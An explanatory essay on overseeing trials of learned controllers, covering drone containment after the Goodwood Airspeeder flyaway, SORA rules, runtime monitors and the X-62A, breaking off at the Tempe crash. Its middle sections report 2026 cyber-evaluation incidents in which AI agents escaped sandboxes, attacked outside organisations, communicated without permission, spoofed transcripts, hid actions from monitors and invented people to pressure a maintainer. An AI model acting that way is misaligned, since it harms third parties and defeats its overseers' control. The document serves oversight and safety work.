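On 4 July 2019 a company flew the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg unmanned quadcopter, in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The aircraft had a remote pilot and no learned controller, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) faced a similar problem. The CAA knew that the aircraft had several single points of failure and couldn't use a geofence because it couldn't measure its own position. The CAA therefore limited the flight to a marked area, a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second, and relied on a kill switch to cut the motors.

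AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report of the UK's air accident investigators, reconstructs how the safety distances were calculated. If someone cut the motors at the maximum height and speed, the aircraft would hit the ground about two seconds later, 22 metres further on. The buffer zone was 45 metres wide, and the spectators' platform stood another 30 metres beyond it. But the calculation allowed no time for anyone to react. If an aircraft entered the buffer at the permitted speed, heading for the spectators, the person at the switch had 2.1 seconds to cut the motors and still bring it down inside the buffer. European guidance published later that year assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds. The aircraft also broke the speed limit and reached 25 metres per second. At that speed it would travel 50 metres after the motors stopped, so even an instant reaction would not have kept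 it within the buffer.

About a minute after take-off, the pilot lost control and the kill switch had no effect. The aircraft levelled itself, held its last throttle setting and climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by flights arriving at Gatwick Airport. It came down when the battery ran out, 875 metres from the take-off point and 40 metres from occupied houses, but nobody was hurt.

If the CAA had assumed that the kill switch would fail, it would have had to consider how far the aircraft could fly on its battery. The battery lasted up to 8 minutes and the stated top speed was 80 km/h, which gives a range of more than 10 kilometres without wind. Chichester, with about 27,000 residents, and a public event with 35,000 visitors were both well within that range. No buffer at the aerodrome would have been large enough, so the operator would have needed a much smaller battery, a strong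 tether or a remote site.

The kill switch also had weaknesses that an inspection could have found. The motors would keep running if the switch lost its own power or didn't receive the command to stop them. Its link was one-way, so nobody would know that it had dropped out until they needed it. The operator tested the control link at the edges of the flight area, but not the kill switch's link. The CAA didn't inspect the aircraft before the flight.

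A safer design keeps the motors running only while the aircraft receives a continuous signal. But interference that blocked the signal would bring the aircraft down, so the ground below would have to be clear. The Code of Federal Regulations addresses this conflict for rockets. The safety system must end the flight if tracking data become invalid and the vehicle could go on to break a safety limit, but operators must set the limits to avoid aborts that would put the public at greater risk than continued flight. Operators must also calculate the risk both with the safety system working and with it failing, a requirement that would have exposed the main gap in the Goodwood calculation.

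### Failures with a shared cause

A drone's geofence and controller often rely on the same satellite positioning. If the measured position is wrong by 300 metres, the controller may steer the drone out of the permitted area while the geofence still registers it as inside.

Suppose the controller would leave the area on one flight in 100, and the geofence fails to stop it one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the drone escapes on one flight in 100,000. But suppose a positioning fault that causes both failures occurs on one flight in 2,000. The drone then escapes at least 50 times as often. Making the geofence ten times as reliable in other respects would hardly reduce that rate. Adding a second position sensor that works on a different principle would help, and so would a tether.

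The Airspeeder's kill switch and flight controls had separate batteries and radio frequencies, but their on-board electronics shared one box. Whether a single fault disabled both is unknown. According to AAIB's summary of the investigation, *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK 4 july 2019* (2021), the investigators could not establish why the pilot lost control.

With a learned controller, the oversight body should also check whether any barrier shares software or hardware with the controller. If the geofence uses the controller's position estimate or runs on the same processor, one error can make both fail. The safest assumption is that the controller will issue the worst command it can at the worst moment, so the evidence has to show that the remaining barriers would still contain the machine.

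### How SORA sets requirements for drones

European aviation authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need full aircraft certification. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the current version, 2.5. SORA's target is fewer than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours.

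Once the target is fixed, an engineer can use the casualty formula to calculate how often the drone may go out of control. If the drone with a casualty area of 10 square metres flies over 500 people per square kilometre, each crash causes 0.005 expected casualties. Counting every casualty as a death, a target of 0.000001 deaths per hour allows the drone to go out of control at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.0002 times per hour, or once in 5,000 hours. SORA builds this kind of reasoning into tables, so the operator doesn't have to estimate a crash probability.

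The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density in the area where it might come down. The maximum speed is the highest that anyone can command, even if the operator plans to fly more slowly, because a drone that is out of control may exceed the planned speed. Measures such as a parachute can reduce the class, and each one-point reduction represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The ground class and a similar class for collisions with other aircraft together determine an assurance level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator needs stronger evidence on design, maintenance, training and other matters.

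Consider a drone 2 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second, in airspace with little other traffic. Suppose the average density in the surrounding area is 3,000 people per square kilometre, there are no large outdoor crowds nearby, and the operator claims no credit for people being indoors. Clearing the flight area changes the requirements as follows:

| | Up to 500 people per km² below | Only participants below |
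|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance level | IV | II |
| Evidence for the design | Verification report from EASA | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Containment required | Low | Medium |

The operator of the cleared site needs less evidence that the drone will stay under control but stronger evidence that it can't get out. This trade-off suits a learned controller because engineers can test a tether or an independent cut-off more thoroughly than they can test a neural network. The surrounding area in this example extends 5.4 kilometres from the permitted flight volume, the distance the drone could cover in three minutes at top speed.

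At every containment level, the operator must end the flight immediately if the drone leaves the permitted volume, and the drone must then come down within a buffer zone on the ground. As a starting point, the buffer should be at least as wide as the maximum flight height. For medium and high containment, no single failure of the drone or a supporting system may take the drone beyond the buffer. EASA suggests a tether, an independent termination system or a separate emergency flight control system.

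A neural network that runs exactly as built but steers the drone out of the area may pass the single-failure test. This is because EASA defines a failure as a part no longer functioning as intended, and errors don't count as failures, though they can cause them. Under a separate requirement, software must follow a recognised development standard if errors in its development could lead directly to flight beyond the buffer. An operator may find it hard to show that a trained network meets this requirement. The practical solution is to keep the network out of the containment system, so that none of its errors can carry the drone past the buffer.

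The SORA version matters when an oversight body compares applications. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) brought version 2.5 into force the day after its publication, which Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) dates to 29 September 2025. Norway accepted new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026. Its permits last two years and follow the version current when the authority granted them, so flights approved under version 2.0 may continue for some time.

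### Harm beyond the crash site

The casualty formula counts only people the machine hits. A drone that falls on an electricity substation in an empty field has zero expected casualties, yet it could cut off power to a hospital. A driverless car that detects a fault and stops in its lane may injure nobody, but on a road with only one lane in each direction, an ambulance could get stuck in the queue behind it. If thirty cars stop at once because of a lost data connection, they may block the detours too.

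EASA leaves damage to critical infrastructure out of SORA because it is hard to quantify and countries differ in how sensitive they are to it. It recommends a separate assessment with the organisations that run the infrastructure, since they know the threats best. Authorities may also consider disruption to a community. The American launch rules go further and set a numerical limit on the chance of disabling a critical asset. Such a limit protects only assets that someone has identified, so the operator of the drone trial should ask the electricity company about nearby lines and substations before choosing the site.

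For the car trial, the oversight body could exclude roads that are the only route to a hospital, limit the number of cars in each district and require a recovery crew that can move a stopped car within a few minutes. An exercise with the local ambulance service would show whether the crew is fast enough. These measures work because traffic jams spread slowly and along known roads. A controller connected to a power grid can affect distant places within seconds, and a software agent may have no physical location to fence off. Trials of such controllers need technical isolation from the live network, which the next section covers.

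### Conditions too mild to find the boundary

Limits on harm can also make a trial less informative. If a permit allows only 5-degree pushes, the balancing robot will never come near a failure boundary that lies between 10 and 25 degrees. A car at 20 km/h has three times as long to react to a pedestrian at a given distance as one at 60 km/h, and needs much less room to stop. Success at the lower speed is therefore weak evidence that the car will succeed at the higher one.

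The operator can often keep people away without making the task easier. A drone can fly in strong gusts over an empty field, and the robot can take a 20-degree push behind a barrier. An oversight body should prefer restrictions that reduce exposure, such as a cleared zone, to those that make the controller's task easier, such as a ban on flying in wind. Some restrictions reduce exposure but also change the task. Flying at night may mean the park is empty, but it also changes what the drone's camera sees. A small battery charge limits how far the drone can fly, but it may also reduce the power available to the motors in a gust.

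A trial kept away from the public can't fully test a controller that has to deal with people. A test on an empty track can't show how a car behaves around impatient drivers and unpredictable children. Dummies, virtual pedestrians and briefed actors can reproduce some of these situations, but they behave as the test team expects.

EASA recognises the same limit when it allows operators to use test hours as evidence. The tests must fully represent the intended operation and include points at its limits and at the corners of the drone's flight envelope. An operator that has flown 3,000 hours without losing control over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre may gain permission to fly over areas with 5,000 people per square kilometre, but only if the other operating conditions stay exactly the same and the operator has dealt with any new hazards in the area. Hours flown in light wind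 would not support a flight in strong wind, even over areas within the original population limit.

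## Isolating software agents under test

A software agent cannot be made safer to test by reducing its weight or battery capacity, as a drone can. Most current agents consist of a language model, which is a program trained to produce text, and a second program that carries out the commands in that text and returns the results. If the computer running those commands is on the internet, the agent can act on systems in other countries within seconds. The operator therefore needs *isolation*, a technical separation of the agent from the outside world that serves the same purpose as a cleared field in a drone test. Engineers often call this a sandbox.

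Isolation matters most when the test concerns a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers. Developers run such tests before release to find out what safeguards a new model needs. In a common format called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of text on a networked machine and instructs the agent to break in and retrieve it. To measure the most the model can do, testers often switch off the filters that block hacking requests from ordinary users. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one hacking test, the company's models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Testers who remove such protections and then ask for an attack depend on isolation to keep it away from other people's systems.

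### What isolation consists of

A tester might build a network for a fictional company, with a web server, a mail server and a database that holds the flag. The network should block every outgoing connection except those on a short list. The tester should then try to reach the internet from all three servers as well as from the agent's starting machine, because an agent that breaks into the database could use any connection left open there.

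The fictional company also needs a web address that doesn't belong to a real business. Otherwise, a single open connection to the internet can let the agent attack that business during the exercise. Nobody can own a public address ending in .test, but such an address makes the exercise look artificial. A tester who wants a realistic address can register it before the exercise.

Passwords and access keys should work only inside the test and expire when it ends. An agent that finds a staff member's real key can do whatever that person can do.

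Agents often need to install software or look things up, so the tester supplies simulated services. For training, OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A service that fetches new material on request is still an internet connection and needs the same scrutiny as any other. Agents meant to work separately also need isolation from each other, or a discovery by one can spread to all of them.

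The operator needs logs that the agent can't alter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an incident in July 2026 and found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. If a separate machine records all network traffic, the operator can check the transcripts against that record.

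A person or program outside the test also has to watch it as it runs and be able to stop it. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* includes this in a similar list and stresses that a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) is not a sufficient sandbox by itself.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement for developing or testing a product under a regulator's supervision, and it need not isolate the product. For example, a company could use one to test a driverless car in traffic on a public street. A developer can also isolate an agent in its own data centre without any regulator knowing about the test.

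### The incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents under test acted on outsiders' systems in several cases. The table combines OpenAI's account with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Irregular is a company that builds and runs tests for AI developers.

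| Test | Outsiders affected | Who authorised the test | Isolation | When the outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data; an application on the cloud platform Modal | OpenAI | In place, but the agents got past it | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but learned its source only about ten days after it began |
| Anthropic, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic, using Irregular's test environment | Misconfigured, leaving the internet open | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, about three months or more after the earliest case; by 30 July it had not reached one organisation |
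| AISI, 25–28 July | Users of the software platform GitHub, including a project's maintainer | AISI | Absent towards the internet, by choice; the barrier around AISI's own systems held | AISI told GitHub before publishing its report in August; the report gives no date for the others |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, communicated without permission. About 700 took part in the attack, according to noze.

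There had been earlier signs that the isolation was failing. An OpenAI team saw an agent gain unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the extent of the problem. They had some weaknesses repaired, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. An oversight body could require, as a condition of the test, that all runs stop after any unauthorised connection, however harmless, until someone has explained it.

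Anthropic and Irregular did not know that their environment was open to the internet. Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs, six of which led to unauthorised access. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Checking the connections before the first run would have been quicker and far more likely to reveal the fault. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, so the operator could not rely on outsiders to report the problem.

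The instructions made matters worse because they wrongly stated that there was no internet access. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In four runs, an older model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. A newer model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic warns that these cases are not a controlled comparison. Instructions should at least be true and state which systems are in scope, but the isolation has to hold even if the agent ignores them.

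Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run by Irregular. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that a test environment inadvertently gave Meta's models access to real systems, and Engadget includes Google in a series of reported incidents. Neither article identifies the outsiders affected or says when they learned of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at Irregular, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website.

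According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in one test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three scenarios, though all three had the same unintended access. Either way, a fault at one supplier affected several developers, much as one positioning fault can make both a drone's controller and its geofence fail. SC Media proposes that contracts entitle customers to learn later whether their runs used a faulty configuration, which requires the supplier to record the configuration used for every run.

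AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and the other two came from a single test of an OpenAI model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 tests, or about one in five, compared with one in 12 for all models together. The tests were not independent, though, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

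In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Difficult tasks contributed to both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty instruction implied that there was no solution within the rules. Testers can check that each task has a permitted solution, and limit the running time if they don't know of one. These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

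Other testers may have had similar incidents without noticing. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Pauses and new controls

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. AISI paused its highest-risk ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most evaluation by 1 October, after tightening its control of internet access, adding monitoring during runs and reassessing how it designs tests. Its staff now have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

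OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused trial-and-error training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Then, on 20 September, an agent in a training environment that was meant to be offline reached an outside chatbot. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the resulting pause lasted almost two weeks and that Anthropic has also disabled live web access in its internal evaluations.

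OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, but it kept some connections to services for measurements, logging and authentication. It used AI agents to attack these services and found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched its systems and tightened the network. Such attacks are good evidence about the barrier only if the attacking agents are at least as capable as the one under test, which is hard to arrange when that agent is the developer's most capable. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

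OpenAI has therefore extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about that breach when it improved the monitor, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a new kind of attack. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitoring system as it stood in July.

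External evaluators found flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system during a pilot of *embedded evaluation*, in which outside researchers work inside a company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each outside organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

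Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team. METR may publish its analysis, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a whole laboratory. He is probably right that there is too much material, since Anthropic's review of past hacking tests alone covered 141,006 runs. But six people could inspect the agents' isolation before the riskiest tests begin, which is a much smaller job.

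In September OpenAI also proposed making safety cases before training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before release. A safety case for a hacking test could resemble the one for the robot in the empty room. Its main claim would be that the agent can't reach anyone else's systems, and the evidence would include the connection checks and the results of attacks on the barrier.

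The White House accord of 29 September is broader and less specific. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company would not need anyone's permission to run a test without outside review.

### Who has to approve a test

Developers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not appear to need a public body's approval before running an internal hacking test. The American and British testing institutes work with developers by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's arrangements with both institutes voluntary, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also describes the British institute's agreements with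 the major developers as voluntary.

Some laws do apply to the developers. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Both cover how a developer manages and reports serious risks, but neither requires a regulator's permission for an individual test of this kind. A later section describes the EU's approval procedure for real-world testing, which covers certain high-risk uses.

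Governments can still obstruct a test. In September the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, which kept British testers from getting the models. It had reversed this policy by 12 October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The restriction concerned who could have the models and did not require anyone to check that a test was safe for outsiders.

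On the same day, the British government announced amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the amendments include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, though many details are still to be settled. Such reports would help the next oversight body, but they are made only after something has gone wrong.

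For now, the operator usually oversees its own tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AISI is a public body, but it also authorised its own test. It admits that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A reviewer from outside the testing team might have asked for a new decision when the model changed.

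Reviewers have no settled technical standard to apply. On 12 October, AISI published its view of which practices are most urgently needed, and it plans to develop them with industry.

### Live internet or a copy

The case for testing on the live internet is that a sealed test can make a dangerous model look safe. A simulated company has a limited number of machines and weaknesses to find, while a real attacker can search the whole internet. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues in Claims Journal that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. If the developer underestimates those abilities, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, which would expose far more people to harm than the test would.

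Software companies have isolated dangerous programs for a generation because mistakes harm people outside the test, who may not find out. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne says there may be victims nobody knows about. This is plausible, because two organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI, which has good reason to want realistic results, now says that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet.

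AISI's later tests suggest that a simulation can reveal a good deal. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that two new OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while an earlier one never succeeded. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI could therefore measure a large advance in ability without targeting a real company. The result doesn't show that the models could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But the simulation could be extended to include a security team that knows about the exercise.

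Diario TI describes a proposal to test agents in levels. Testers would begin with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to external systems only in exceptional cases, to an explicit list of destinations, with human approval for some actions. This seems a better default than a permanent ban or an open connection, because before moving up a level, testers have to say what the current one cannot measure. If the agent needs to download something, a local copy will usually do. To find out whether an agent can deceive people, testers can recruit volunteers and prevent the agent from contacting anyone else. If the test requires a real company's network, the list should contain systems whose owners have agreed to the attack, and the test network should block all other destinations.

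## Monitors, backup controllers and human supervisors

A cleared field or an isolated network limits the damage after a learned controller fails. An operator can also try to prevent the damage by taking control away from it in time. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks the machine during operation and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler *backup controller* that engineers understand better. A safety driver or pilot can do the same by hand. Monitors and people can both fail, so the oversight body needs evidence about them too.

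### Switching to a backup in time

The best-known arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In a typical version, the following steps happen many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying out the command for one time step.
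3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the proposed command. If not, a switch sends the backup's command to the machine instead.

As long as the monitor's predictions are right, the machine stays in the backup's *recoverable region*, whatever the learned controller proposes. This region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. Engineers therefore need to find this region rather than the learned controller's failure boundary, which is usually easier because the backup does so little. A car's backup, for example, might only brake in a straight line.

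The monitor has to act well before anything goes visibly wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

An engineer can derive the switching rule for a braking car from school physics. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the brakes take effect t seconds after the monitor triggers. The car covers v·t in that time. The brakes then reduce its speed by a metres per second every second, so it stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a). The monitor must therefore switch while the distance d to the obstacle still satisfies

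d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23.25 metres to stop, of which it travels 4.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking.

A real monitor needs a larger margin. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks. If the learned controller is accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the monitor triggers, and the car keeps accelerating until the brakes act, it reaches 15.9 metres per second and needs 25.7 metres to stop.

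More complicated machines may have no such formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends safely, for example with a car at rest or an aeroplane circling in clear air. Each successful check also gives the machine a recovery plan to follow if the next check fails. However, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that predictions can become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

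The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth, which wears out parts and alarms passengers. A *latched* monitor keeps the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as a person having examined the problem. Latching seems the better default for a trial, because an unexpected intervention is often the first sign that the learned controller doesn't behave as the operator predicted.

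### False alarms

A monitor that triggers too early interrupts safe operation, so people may switch it off. The developers of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system took this risk seriously. The system, in service since 2014, monitors a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

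Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that preventing collisions was only the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

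In a trial of a learned controller, an unnecessary intervention usually wastes only a test run. The oversight body can therefore insist on a more cautious setting than a fighter pilot would accept. But the number of false alarms still matters in trials on public roads, where a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

### Correcting commands gradually

A switch to a backup is abrupt. A *safety filter* instead changes the learned controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

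dh(x)/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here dh(x)/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the braking car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2a), leaving out the delay for simplicity. If α(h) is 0.5h and u is the car's acceleration, the condition works out as

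u ≤ a(0.5h/v − 1)

With the car at 15 metres per second and brakes capable of 6 m/s², the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 63.75 m | 45 m | 3 m/s² |
| 48.75 m | 30 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | −3 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learned controller brakes early enough by itself, the filter changes nothing.

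The guarantee depends on the choice of h. If the engineer used the distance d alone as the margin, the condition would become v ≤ 0.5d. A car 30 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second would just satisfy it, but to keep satisfying it the car would have to slow down at 7.5 m/s², which is harder than its brakes allow. An oversight body should therefore ask for proof that the machine can obey the filter from every state in the claimed safe region.

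The safety filter in the formation flight described earlier is of this kind. One of the main goals of Hobbs and colleagues was to flight-test such a filter on a full-scale aircraft for the first time.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 in which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental control software. *Safety trips*, which date from the late 1990s, protect the aircraft. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, they monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

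According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitored quantities can include airspeed, roll rate, the forces on the airframe and how fast the control surfaces move. The trips keep experiments within a smaller range of flight than the aircraft can safely handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models, but left the trips unchanged. Learned controllers flew the aircraft in 12 tests that December. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) quotes an official who says the trips were key to the pace of testing. The team could update a controller using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, without safety or airworthiness problems. Edwards Air Force Base reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights.

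Such speed would be hard to justify if each version needed its own proof of safety. On the X-62A, the main safeguards were the trips and the safety pilot, and neither depended on which version was flying. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that Simplex in general doesn't require engineers to verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes, but they add that the mechanism shouldn't replace all confidence in that controller.

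Gray called every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, though this is the programme's assessment of its own work. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. That is encouraging, but it leaves out any automatic trips, which an oversight body would also want to count.

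The trips also don't cover every danger, because an aircraft can stay within every limit on speed and roll and still fly into another aircraft. In the formation flight, Hobbs and colleagues therefore use the safety filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area, with the safety pilot as a further backup. The pilot may have very little time to react. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft in the dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the gap in 1.1 seconds.

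The Air Force has continued to work on automatic limits. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 it tested an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tried improved safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits.

### When the assumptions fail

The switching rule depends on how accurately the engineers know the backup's performance. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s² instead of 6. The car would then need 42 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If the monitor still switched to the backup at 23.25 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 10.6 metres per second, or 38 km/h. A permit should either limit the trial to conditions in which the operator has measured the backup's performance, or require the monitor to adjust the switching distance for grip.

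The monitor also needs correct measurements, from sensors and software that don't share the learned controller's errors. Bad data can make the backup dangerous. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit could cause the F-16's system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its data sources and must not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. This avoids a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft unprotected, so the pilot has to know when it happens.

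Other people may not behave as the engineers assumed. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car in the example, the car can't stop in time, however good its monitor is. Engineers could allow for someone stepping out from behind any parked van, but the car would have to drive much more slowly, at no more than about 22 km/h to stop within 5 metres. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the lead aircraft will fly a planned manoeuvre with limited deviations and that no other traffic will be close. An operator can enforce such assumptions on a test range, but not on a busy street.

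Two safety limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave the permitted area, a system with separate monitors may climb first and cross the boundary. The operator should decide beforehand which limit takes priority and test what happens when both apply at once.

Some dangers develop too slowly for a typical monitor to catch. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing methods focus on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A vehicle can pass all these checks and still make a choice that prevents it from finishing its route within its remaining budget. A drone, for instance, could avoid every obstacle and then run out of battery over a village.

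The main difficulty with software agents is that many of their actions have no recovery manoeuvre. Stopping an agent won't recall an email it has sent or undo an attack on someone else's server, so a monitor has to check such commands before the computer runs them. A monitor that only reads the logs afterwards can do no more than limit further damage.

### The crash in Tempe

Many operators rely on a person to catch whatever the automatic safeguards miss. On the evening of 18 March 2018, this arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

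| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
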